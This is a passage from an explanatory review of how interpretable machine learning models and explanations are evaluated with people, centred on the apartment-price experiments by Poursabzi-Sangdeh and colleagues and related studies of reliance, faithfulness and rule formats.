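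The right outcome to measure depends on why someone wants an interpretable model. Caruana argues that doctors can find a model's faults by reading it. To test that, researchers could plant a fault like the one about asthma and count the doctors who find it. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to defend their interests. Researchers could test this by giving benefit claimants a decision based on a wrong income figure and seeing how many manage to contest it. Showing that clerks can add up points correctly would not support either claim.

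Some developers reply that their model is interpretable by design and needs no test. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found this reply when they reviewed the literature for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They compare an explanation to a signal, because the sender of a signal cannot assume that anyone has received and understood it. They also cite evidence that experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand methods they helped to design. Like London, they compare AI models to drugs, which companies must test in trials no matter how plausible the biology is, but they apply the comparison to claims that a model is explainable.

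The argument applies only where someone needs to understand the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that sorting letters by postal code and avoiding aircraft collisions need no explanation, either because mistakes matter little or because long use has shown that the system works.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels. The last column applies each to the clinic.

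| Level | Participants | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Intended users or other experts in the field | The real task, or part of it | Clerks use the score for a month to choose whom to telephone |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay participants | A simplified task | Crowd workers predict the score's output for invented patients |
| Functionally-grounded | None | A formal measure | A computer counts the items in the score |

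Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence because they measure how well the model serves its intended purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that researchers should compare the model's explanations with those a person would give. For the clinic, that would mean checking whether clerks do as well with the score as with advice from an experienced colleague.

Human-grounded tests are cheaper and suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to produce a different output.

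Functionally-grounded tests cost the least, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the measure they use. For example, CORELS, the program that found Rudin's three rules, produces short lists by adding a penalty $\lambda$ for each extra rule, but only an experiment can show whether people use a list of three rules better than a list of six. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept functionally-grounded tests when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

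To find out which measures can stand in for which real tasks, they proposed a large table with a row for each task, a column for each method and an entry for how well people performed. Each entry would need its own experiment. Nine years later, in *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) still call for this kind of work, asking researchers to test whether properties such as brevity or stability help in each task.

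Two experiments on credit card and online shopping fraud suggest that a test of explanations needs a realistic set-up as well as the right people. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), professional fraud analysts reviewed payments that a retailer's model was uncertain about, and accepted or declined them using the model's risk score and an explanation. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) built on that study but changed the set-up to be closer to the analysts' actual work. It reached contrasting conclusions and found that popular general-purpose explanation methods did not help.

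### How often researchers test with people

Suh and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested an evaluation with people. The team read these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, reported a study with people.

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, found a much higher share. They read the main text of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, and 22% included a user study. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. About 16 of the 312 papers, or 23% of those with a user study, used experts in the field.

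The two reviews differ partly because Suh and colleagues relied on keywords. Their search counted a paper as a possible human evaluation only if a word such as "human" or "user" came just before one such as "experiment", "test", "feedback" or "interview". Neither "user study" nor "participants" qualifies, so the search would miss the 2018 abstract by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which reports experiments with 3,800 participants. An abstract may also omit a user study. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) allowed for this by keeping papers that mentioned no user study if the results suggested there had been one.

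The reviews also covered different papers. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method. The 18,254 papers in Suh and colleagues' review include work that uses explanations for scientific discovery, which they accept probably doesn't need a broad test with people. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search missed nine out of ten studies with people, the true share of papers reporting one would be only 7%.

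Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They estimated that 11% of the papers included user studies, while 56% tested faithfulness or claimed to. The language model agreed with the researchers on 22 of the 25 answers they checked. The survey left out conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

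| Review | Papers | How the reviewers found user studies | Share with a user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 | Reading the main text | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 | Questions to a language model | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 | Keywords, then reading 253 papers | 0.7% |

The 0.7% is best read as a lower bound. But all three reviews find that most papers do not test their claims with people, and some of the existing tests are poor. Of the 128 studies that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many studies asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse method.

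### Explanations that people like

Asking people what they think of an explanation can be harmful as well as uninformative. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes *descriptive* explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from *persuasive* ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. People tend to trust and understand models that match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, users can therefore favour the less faithful explanation. A doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous might prefer an explanation of the pneumonia network that left asthma out, and would then miss the fault.

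Herman expects publication to make this worse, because researchers will publish the methods that score best with users and others will copy them, moving the field towards explanations that people find agreeable. Herman proposes two steps. Researchers would first produce the most faithful explanation they can and check it by computation. They would then adapt it to users, for example by cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10, and test that change with people. Separating the steps would make the loss of faithfulness visible.

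Herman also suggests putting the user's expectations into the calculation that produces the explanation, as a term such as

$$C_{\text{user}} \sum_i \left(y_{\text{user}}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{\text{expl}}(x_i)\right)^2$$

Here $y_{\text{user}}(x_i)$ is what the user expects for case $i$, $\hat{y}_{\text{expl}}(x_i)$ is what the explanation predicts, and $C_{\text{user}}$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. When $C_{\text{user}}$ is zero, the user's expectations have no influence. Herman concedes that finding out what users expect takes a lot of resources and that the result will be incomplete.

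This objection is strong against opinion surveys but weaker against tests of people's decisions, because someone who has to catch the model's errors will do badly with an explanation that hides them. But the test must include cases the model gets wrong. If the model is always right, an explanation that persuades people to accept every output will earn a perfect score.

An interpretable model is its own explanation, so users can favour an unfaithful explanation only if someone simplifies the model for them. They can still favour a model that agrees with their beliefs over one that predicts better. The surgeons in London's breast cancer example, for instance, would probably have liked a model that agreed with them.

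### Guessing the model's answer and making a decision

Many user studies ask people to predict the model's output, which is a proxy task, or to say how much they trust the model. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such results carry over to decisions. Crowd workers saw 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI predicted whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was wrong about six of them. Its explanation was four photographs of plates presented as similar for half the plates, and a list of the main ingredients it had detected for the other half.

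In the first experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw recommendations alone, and 18 had no help.

| Task | Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the AI's answer | Trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% |
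| | Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| | Correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding for themselves | Trusted this AI more | 35% | 65% |
| | Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who guessed the AI's answers preferred explanations that showed similar plates, while people who made decisions preferred explanations that listed ingredients. Yet the people making decisions caught more of the AI's errors when they saw similar plates. A designer who chose the explanation people preferred in the second experiment would have picked the one that led to more overreliance on the AI.

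Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because people must study the explanation to guess an AI's answer, but can skip it and accept the advice when making a decision. However, the first experiment paid $2 and the second $5, and participants were not randomly assigned between them, so the reversal in preference might have other causes. The gap between preference and performance in the second experiment is better supported because the same 65 people supplied both measures. The team repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

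Explanations helped overall. People got 46% of the plates right on their own, 68% with the AI's recommendations alone and 74% with explanations as well. The AI alone would have got 75%, about one percentage point more than people who had both.

The team also asked 11 people to make the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people in the guessing experiment had. Speaking may have made them examine the explanations more carefully. The group was small, but the result suggests that the way researchers observe people can change what those people do.

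### Measuring reliance

Raees and Papangelis warn against inferring reliance from trust. They found no agreed measure of appropriate reliance in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten counted only overreliance and underreliance, which the review calls the traditional view. Ten others also took into account what people had answered before seeing the advice. The remaining two assessed whether the technology's influence on people's decisions was beneficial or harmful.

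Clerk B from the appointment clinic shows why the first answers matter. She accepted two of the model's five wrong predictions, so her overreliance is 40% on the traditional view. Suppose she was right about four of these five cases before seeing the advice. She had already given the same wrong answer as the model in the fifth, so the advice misled her only once. She kept three of her four correct answers, so her *relative self-reliance* is 75%. Suppose also that she began with wrong answers in six cases where the model was right, and switched to the model's answer in three. Her *relative AI reliance* is then 50%. Unlike the 40%, these two figures separate the effect of the advice from mistakes she would have made anyway.

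To get these figures, researchers have to ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, and this may itself improve decisions. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to make a preliminary decision. If clerks will see the model's prediction as soon as they open a patient's record, an experiment that makes them decide first may overstate how many errors they will catch. Researchers could measure the difference by adding a group that sees the advice immediately.

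### What researchers can test without people

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes a model, so people's opinions are poor evidence of it. If an explanation looks unreasonable, it may be wrong, or it may accurately describe an unreasonable model. Nauta and colleagues collected tests that don't rely on opinion. In one, researchers apply the explanation method to an interpretable model and compare the explanation with the model's known workings. In another, they scramble a neural network's internal numbers and check that the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it cannot be describing what the network computed, though an explanation that changes may still be wrong. In a third, they remove the inputs that the explanation ranks as most important and measure how much the prediction changes.

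Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a method may pass some of these tests of faithfulness and fail others, because each test captures a different aspect of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the evaluation of faithfulness as an open problem for this reason. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the choice of test needs a justification based on what the explanation is for and what rules govern it. Its example is a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo for choosing which reasons to give in notices of adverse decisions. A computer can run the test, but a person has to decide which comparison matters to the people who receive these notices.

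*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that an explanation that convinces people without being faithful may be the worst case. Post-hoc explanations therefore need to be tested both for whether they accurately describe the model and for whether they help people. A points score needs only the second test, because the score is itself the model's calculation. The advantage Rudin claims for interpretable models is real, but it does not show that people benefit from reading them.

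Computational tests also have practical advantages. Small changes in settings can produce thousands of different explanations, too many to test with people, and an early user study may lead researchers to abandon a good idea. Some researchers now use language models as substitute participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests whether 14 models rank explanations as people did in five user studies. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models this way but says they do not replace studies with real people. A simulated user is another proxy, so the condition Doshi-Velez and Kim set applies to it too.

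### What a sound test must measure

For a deployment decision, the main outcome is the quality of the decisions people make with the model. Researchers have to measure it separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, because the previous section's formula for wrong decisions uses both the share of the model's errors that people correct and the share of its correct answers that they change to wrong ones.

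The food experiment shows what an overall score can hide. With similar plates, people corrected 63% of the AI's errors and spoiled 22% of its correct answers. With ingredients, they corrected 48% and spoiled 19%. The formula gives these shares of wrong decisions:

| AI's error rate | Similar plates | List of ingredients | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, as in the experiment | 25.8% | 27.3% | 25% |
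| 10%, if people behaved the same | 23.5% | 22.3% | 10% |

With the more accurate AI, the list of ingredients leads to higher total accuracy, because there are fewer errors for people to catch and more correct answers for them to change to wrong ones. The difference between 22% and 19% may be due to chance, and people might behave differently with a better AI. But if a study reported only total accuracy, a hospital could not work out what to expect from a model with a different error rate.

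To isolate the effect of readability, researchers must give two groups the same predictions and let only one group see how the model works. A points score and a random forest make different predictions, so a hospital choosing between them should also compare the performance of staff using each model, each model alone, and staff with no model. The participants should be the staff who will use the model, working under their usual time pressure, and some cases should contain the kind of error the hospital hopes they will catch.

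## The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four pre-registered experiments to test whether people use a model better when they can read it. They first posted the paper in 2018 and published it in 2021. Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with the help of a model's prediction. The researchers chose this task because many people have thought about buying a home. They recruited 3,800 US crowd workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk: 1,250 for the first experiment, then 750, 1,000 and 800. Nobody could take part twice.

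### One model in four presentations

Participants saw eight facts, or *features*, about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, floor area, maintenance fee, days on the market, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its *coefficient*, and adds up the results. Chance decided whether a participant got a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area, the two most predictive) or all eight. Chance also decided whether the screen showed the coefficients or only the prediction. In the first experiment the groups had these sizes:

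| | Coefficients visible | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | 248 | 247 |
| Eight features | 247 | 256 |

Another 252 people had no model.

The team made both versions give the same predictions so that, apart from luck, any difference between the groups' estimates had to come from what was on the screen. They fitted the two-feature model first and kept its numbers fixed while they fitted coefficients for the other six features. They picked ordinary apartments for which the two versions agreed after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Both versions explained 82% of the variation in prices.

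The two-feature model, in dollars, was

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

To see whether people would catch a large error, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model's price for it was

$$1{,}050{,}000 + 726{,}000 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}516{,}000$$

which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom the price would have been $816,000. The two extra bathrooms add 2 × $350,000 = $700,000, because a linear model adds the same amount for every bathroom, however little space is left for anything else. This works well enough for ordinary apartments, and those in the experiments with two bathrooms had two or three bedrooms.

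The invented apartment has no selling price, but $1.5 million is almost certainly too high, since two slightly larger apartments in the experiments, each with one bedroom and one bathroom, had sold for $849,000 and $1.17 million. The team also used a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million, but it had sold for $649,000. In the first three experiments, participants always saw the invented apartment and this real one last, because people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

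### Following the model and catching its errors

The first experiment began with ten practice apartments. For each one, participants saw the model's prediction, gave their own estimate and then learned the actual price. They then moved on to twelve new apartments, whose actual prices they were not told. For each of these, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, said how confident they were in it, and gave their own estimate. Everyone received $2.50, regardless of accuracy.

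The team had registered three hypotheses. The first was that people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients would guess its predictions best. The second was that, on ordinary apartments, they would also follow their model more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. The third was that the groups would differ in how well they corrected the model's large errors. The researchers expected visible coefficients to help people correct these errors, but they did not register a direction because understanding a model might also lead people to follow it more.

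The table gives the average results for the ten ordinary apartments.

| | Two features, visible | Eight features, visible | Two features, hidden | Eight features, hidden | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 | |
| Distance between own estimate and the model's | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 | |
| Error in estimating the selling price | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |

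Statistical tests compare such differences with what chance would produce. The statistic $t$ is a difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one sample to the next. A similar statistic, $F$, compares several groups. The $p$-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no true difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when $p$ is below 0.05.

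The first hypothesis was right. People who saw the two coefficients guessed the model's predictions much better than everyone else ($t = -12.06$, $p < 0.001$). One would expect this with a short model, since they only had to multiply and add. People who saw eight coefficients made larger errors than people who saw none.

The second hypothesis was wrong. On average, people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients ended up $4,000 farther from their model's predictions than people who saw the eight-feature black box, and the difference was not significant ($t = 0.67$, $p = 0.5$). The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about $8,000 closer to about $16,000 farther away. Even $8,000 is less than 1% of the average selling price of $1.2 million, so any benefit is probably too small to matter.

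The participants who had a model would have done better by copying its prediction every time. The predictions missed the actual prices of these ten apartments by about $165,000 on average, while these participants' own estimates missed by at least $232,000.

For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw coefficients, whether two or eight, stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who saw a black box ($F = 8.81$, $p = 0.003$). Visible coefficients had led to more overreliance, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million.

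For the real apartment with two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price ($p = 0.379$), but people who saw coefficients estimated the sale price less accurately ($F = 31.98$, $p < 0.001$). Both results can hold because the first measure ignores whether an estimate is above or below the model's price. If the model's price is $1.2 million and the apartment sold for less, estimates of $1 million and $1.4 million are equally far from the model's price, but the $1 million estimate is closer to the sale price.

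New York prices may simply have confused people from elsewhere in the country, so in the second experiment the team divided prices and maintenance fees by ten to bring them close to the American median. This time the team also registered a direction for the third hypothesis, predicting that people who saw coefficients would correct the model less, especially on the more unusual apartment.

In the second experiment, people who saw the two coefficients again guessed the predictions best ($t = -10.41$, $p < 0.001$) and again did not follow the model significantly more closely than the group with the eight-feature black box ($p = 0.626$). People who saw coefficients corrected the model less on the apartment with three bathrooms ($t = -4.16$, $p < 0.001$), but the difference was not quite significant on the one with two bathrooms ($p = 0.069$). The result about errors had surprised the researchers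 in the first experiment, but they predicted it before the second, which makes it more credible. The effect was modest, at about 0.2 in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second when converted to Hedges' $g$.

### Weight of advice

To separate reliance from agreement, the third experiment used *weight of advice*, a measure from research on how people take advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

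Here $m$ is the model's prediction, $u_1$ is the person's estimate before seeing it, and $u_2$ is their estimate afterwards. Suppose the model predicts $1.2 million. One person estimates $800,000 at first and $1.1 million afterwards, so the weight is 300,000/400,000, or 0.75. Another person estimates $1.1 million both times, so the weight is 0. Both final estimates are $100,000 from the prediction, although only the first person relied on it.

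The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the prediction, and the team left those cases out. It also doesn't account for direction, so a person who moved from $800,000 to $500,000, away from the prediction, would still score 0.75.

In a pilot study, the team first asked participants to estimate each apartment's price just before showing them the model's prediction. People who could see the two-feature model gave initial estimates that were closer to the predictions they had not yet seen ($t = -3.42$, $p < 0.001$). They had apparently learned from earlier apartments how the model weighted bathrooms and square footage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call this an interesting potential benefit of simple, transparent models. But this learning also spoiled the comparison, because the initial estimates were supposed to be free of the model's influence.

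In the full experiment, participants therefore estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard of any model. They then saw each apartment again, with their first estimate and the model's prediction, and gave a final estimate. A fifth group saw the eight-feature model's predictions labeled "Human Expert". The label did not significantly change how much weight people gave the advice ($p = 0.704$).

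The average weight of advice was 0.64 for each model with visible coefficients, 0.55 for the two-feature black box and 0.60 for the eight-feature black box. The planned comparison was again between the visible two-feature model and the eight-feature black box, and the difference was not significant ($t = 1.27$, $p = 0.205$).

This comparison changes both the number of features and whether the coefficients are visible. The paper's appendix also tests the effect of visibility alone. In the third experiment, people who saw coefficients gave the advice more weight ($F = 10.47$, $p = 0.001$), and their final estimates were about $12,000 closer to it ($p = 0.041$). In the first experiment, the final estimates of people who saw coefficients were about $12,000 farther from the advice ($p = 0.016$). The paper's discussion does not mention these results. The effects are small, and because they point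 in opposite directions, they do not support a general claim that readable models make people rely more, or less, on their advice.

The third experiment also failed to reproduce the result about errors. People who saw coefficients corrected the model's price about as well as the others, both for the apartment with two bathrooms ($p = 0.337$) and for the one with three ($p = 0.847$). A small sample is very unlikely to be the reason, since the four groups had about 800 people in total, more than in the second experiment. The researchers had changed the procedure and proposed two ways this could have affected the result.

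One is *anchoring*, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they can see. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while looking at their guess of the model's prediction. Those who could see the two-feature model guessed its prediction accurately, so for the odd apartment they were looking at a number that was far too high. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, and guessed lower. In the third experiment, everyone was instead looking at their own first estimate, made without any model.

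The other possible explanation is *information overload*. The researchers suggest that a display full of coefficients and sums distracts people from the apartment, so they don't notice that it has three bathrooms and one bedroom. In the third experiment, participants studied every apartment before any coefficients appeared.

### A warning about unusual apartments

The fourth experiment tested this explanation. The researchers dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, which removed that anchor, and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw the model's coefficients and half did not. Half of each group saw a red warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Both of the odd apartments were invented. One was the apartment from before. The other had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the model priced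 it at $1.1 million.

| Average estimate | Visible, no warning | Hidden, no warning | Visible, warning | Hidden, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without a warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less, for both the larger apartment ($t = -3.65$, $p < 0.001$) and the smaller one ($t = -3.51$, $p < 0.001$). They had not made a guess first, so anchoring on one cannot be the whole explanation. With the warning, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference for either apartment ($p = 0.996$ and $p = 0.101$). The warning also lowered estimates overall ($p < 0.001$ for each apartment).

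Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues interpret this as support for information overload. The result fits that explanation, but the evidence is indirect because they did not record where people looked or what they were thinking. They also used the warning to ask participants to take the odd layout into account when making predictions, so it may have worked partly as an instruction to change their estimates. Another explanation is that people find a result more convincing when they can follow the calculation. A warning could weaken that effect too, even if participants had already noticed the three bathrooms.

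It is also unclear how much the warning reduced the harm from visible coefficients in particular, rather than helping all participants. For the larger apartment, the gap between visible and hidden coefficients shrank from $110,000 to almost nothing, a bigger change than chance would likely produce. For the smaller one, it shrank from $110,000 to $50,000, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone could explain that change.

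For someone designing a screen, it may be more useful to compare the warning with hiding the coefficients. Among people who saw coefficients, the warning lowered the average estimate by $160,000 for the larger apartment and $140,000 for the smaller. Hiding the coefficients lowered it by $110,000 for both apartments. But the researchers knew which apartments were odd and showed the warning only for those. A hospital or lender would need a way to detect unusual cases, and staff might ignore the warnings if many of them were false alarms. The researchers suggest training a second model to detect such cases, and hiding coefficients until a user asks for them, but they did not test either idea.

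### Findings the researchers had not registered

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients said they were slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature black box. The difference was a quarter of a point on a five-point scale ($t = 4.27$, $p < 0.001$), but they followed the model no more closely. The team had not registered a hypothesis about confidence, and in the second experiment the difference was much smaller and not significant ($p = 0.303$). The first result is therefore weak evidence that readable models raise confidence.

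After the fourth experiment, the researchers reanalyzed the first two, comparing the group that saw all eight coefficients with the other three groups that had a model. The eight-coefficient group was worst at guessing the model's predictions, followed the model least on ordinary apartments and made the largest errors about selling prices. All three differences were significant in both experiments. Information overload would produce this pattern, but the researchers looked for it after seeing the graphs, so it is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it in advance.

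The loss of accuracy was also small. In the first experiment, the best and worst of the four groups with a model differed by $16,000, about 1% of the average selling price. Having a model made a much bigger difference. On ordinary apartments, people with a model were about $94,000 more accurate than people without one ($p < 0.001$). On the apartment with two bathrooms, where the model was badly wrong, people without a model were more accurate ($p < 0.001$). Accuracy therefore depended far more on whether the model was right than on whether it was interpretable.

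### How far the results reach

The experiments isolate the effect of presentation very well, but they leave out part of the choice a hospital faces. Every participant with a model was using a linear regression, even those who saw it as a black box and had no reason to think it was so simple. The experiments therefore cannot show whether replacing a random forest with a points score would lead to better decisions.

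All the evidence about errors comes from three apartments, two of them invented, and in each case the model made the same mistake of adding too much to the price for extra bathrooms. Because the experiments had thousands of participants, we can be fairly certain how similar people respond to this mistake, but not how they would respond to a different one. For example, someone who can read a model might be better at catching a wrongly entered floor area, because they could redo the calculation.

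The participants were crowd workers who received a fixed payment for a short task, regardless of their accuracy, so they had little reason to study the coefficients. An estate agent who values apartments might know at once that a third bathroom in a small apartment is not worth $350,000. The agent might also learn the model's weaknesses over several months, which nobody could do in one session.

The models may also have put people off. Users of the two-feature version knew six things about each apartment that the model didn't use, and nobody told them that adding these would hardly improve its predictions. Researchers on decision-making call this the "broken leg" problem, after the example of a model that predicts well how often people go to the cinema but has no information about who has just broken a leg. In the eight-feature version, the coefficient for total rooms was negative because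 the number of rooms overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. A participant could easily have taken this for a mistake.

Reading the model's coefficients helped the researchers design the odd apartments, because they could see that $350,000 was too much for an extra bathroom when nothing else changed. As with asthma in the pneumonia model, experts looking for faults found one by reading the model. But participants who saw the same number while pricing an apartment corrected the error less than those who didn't. This supports reading a model before deployment more than relying on users to catch its errors one case at a time.

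### Later experiments with similar designs

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published their data and code, so others can check the analysis. Later researchers have mostly varied the design instead of repeating it.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested whether the findings generalise. They kept the same kind of participant and the housing topic but changed the task. In each of ten rounds, 796 Mechanical Turk workers saw charts of the features that mattered most to two models of Airbnb prices, and picked the model they thought would be more accurate in New York. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was the right answer. The charts described linear models or came from SHAP, and a control group saw made-up numbers as a placebo.

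The number of features in the chart, from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect on how often people chose correctly. People can simulate a short model better, so this result suggests that being able to simulate a model may not help them judge how good it is. The results also depended on the data. With one set of features, people who saw charts of ridge regression, a kind of linear model, chose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% for the placebo. When the researchers added eight features, the figures were 47% for ridge regression, 60% for the placebo and 70% for SHAP. The placebo group probably did well because each screen also displayed an error for each model, and picking the model with the lower error was right in six rounds out of ten, although Dinu and colleagues had told participants not to rely on the errors.

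A more recent experiment avoids two limits of the apartment studies, which used a linear model and paid participants a flat fee. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour, and offered a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. The model was additive, like Caruana's, with a separate curve for each of six features, such as temperature and time of day. A randomly chosen group of participants saw the curves. Some participants had to choose, before they started, whether to use the model for all 20 predictions or work alone.

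People who saw the curves made slightly smaller errors and chose the model slightly more often, though the difference in choice was not significant. Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles did significantly increase the share who chose it. The result about the curves is less conclusive than the apartment results, because only 180 participants faced the choice and the study could have missed an increase of more than ten percentage points. Bohlen and colleagues measured average error, so the study does not show whether the curves helped anyone catch a large mistake.

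Other researchers have changed the houses or what people know about them. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses data that Guo and colleagues released in 2025, in which 437 people each valued 12 houses from a pool of 240. As in the third apartment experiment, participants made all their own estimates before seeing any advice. The large pool makes the results less likely to depend on a few unusual houses, but the study varied the explanations, not whether people could see the model's coefficients.

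*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) used a stronger version of the "broken leg" problem. Its participants knew three facts about each house that the linear model lacked. The researchers chose the three facts that, on their own, best predicted the price. These participants therefore had a much better reason to overrule the model than those in the apartment experiments, where the six extra features hardly improved the predictions.

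The apartment experiments did not record what people thought when they looked at coefficients, but *Comparables XAI* (2026) provides some evidence. Its participants estimated house prices, salaries or energy use with several kinds of explanation, one of which showed the factors of a linear regression. Some participants, who tended to have technical backgrounds, liked seeing the factors, while others struggled to understand them. With a related explanation, which adjusted the prices of similar houses, one participant only checked that each adjustment went in a sensible direction and then followed the system's price. A person who did this in the apartment experiments would have accepted $350,000 for a third bathroom, because an extra bathroom usually raises an apartment's price.

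## Experiments on the size and form of simple models

The apartment experiments compared only linear models, with either two or eight coefficients. A hospital that wants a readable model has other choices to make, such as how many rules to allow and whether to present them as a tree, a table, a list or a points score. Between 2011 and 2020, several research groups measured which of these options people can follow.

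### One rule in four forms

Suppose the appointment clinic decides to telephone every patient with at least 2 points on its score, which means a risk of 27% or more. Patients reach 2 points if they missed an appointment in the past 12 months, or if they are under 40 and booked more than 30 days ahead. The clinic could drop the points and give its clerks the same rule as a decision tree:

- Missed an appointment in the past 12 months?
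  - Yes: telephone.
  - No: under 40?
    - No: do not telephone.
    - Yes: booked more than 30 days ahead?
      - Yes: telephone.
      - No: do not telephone.

A decision table has a row for each combination of facts:

| Missed an appointment | Under 40 | Booked more than 30 days ahead | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Telephone |
| No | Yes | Yes | Telephone |
| No | Yes | No | Do not telephone |
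| No | No | Either | Do not telephone |

A clerk reads a rule list from the top and stops at the first rule that fits:

1. If the patient missed an appointment in the past 12 months, telephone.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is under 40 and booked more than 30 days ahead, telephone.
3. Otherwise, do not telephone.

The work involved depends on the patient as well as the format:

| Format | Patient who missed an appointment | Patient aged 34, none missed, booked two weeks ahead |
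|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 fact | 3 facts |
| Table | 1 fact, 1 row | 3 facts, 3 rows |
| List | 1 fact, 1 rule | 3 facts, 3 rules |
| Points score | 3 facts, 2 additions, 1 comparison | 3 facts, 2 additions, 1 comparison |

The tree, the table and the list require the same facts in the same order, so they differ only in how a clerk finds the next step. In the tree, she follows a branch straight to it. In the table, she moves along a row and drops to another when a cell doesn't fit. In the list, she has to remember that "otherwise" means every earlier rule has failed. The points score takes the most work, but it also gives her the level of risk.

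The best format may also depend on the question. If the 34-year-old asks what would have led to a call, a clerk can compare her row with the two rows that end in "telephone" and see that either a missed appointment or an earlier booking would have been enough. But tables can grow quickly. Without merged rows, a table for $n$ yes-or-no facts has $2^n$ rows, which is 8 for three facts and 1,024 for ten.

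### Tables, trees and rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) used a credit-scoring problem to test these formats on inexperienced users. The users answered more accurately with decision tables than with the other formats, and they also preferred the tables.

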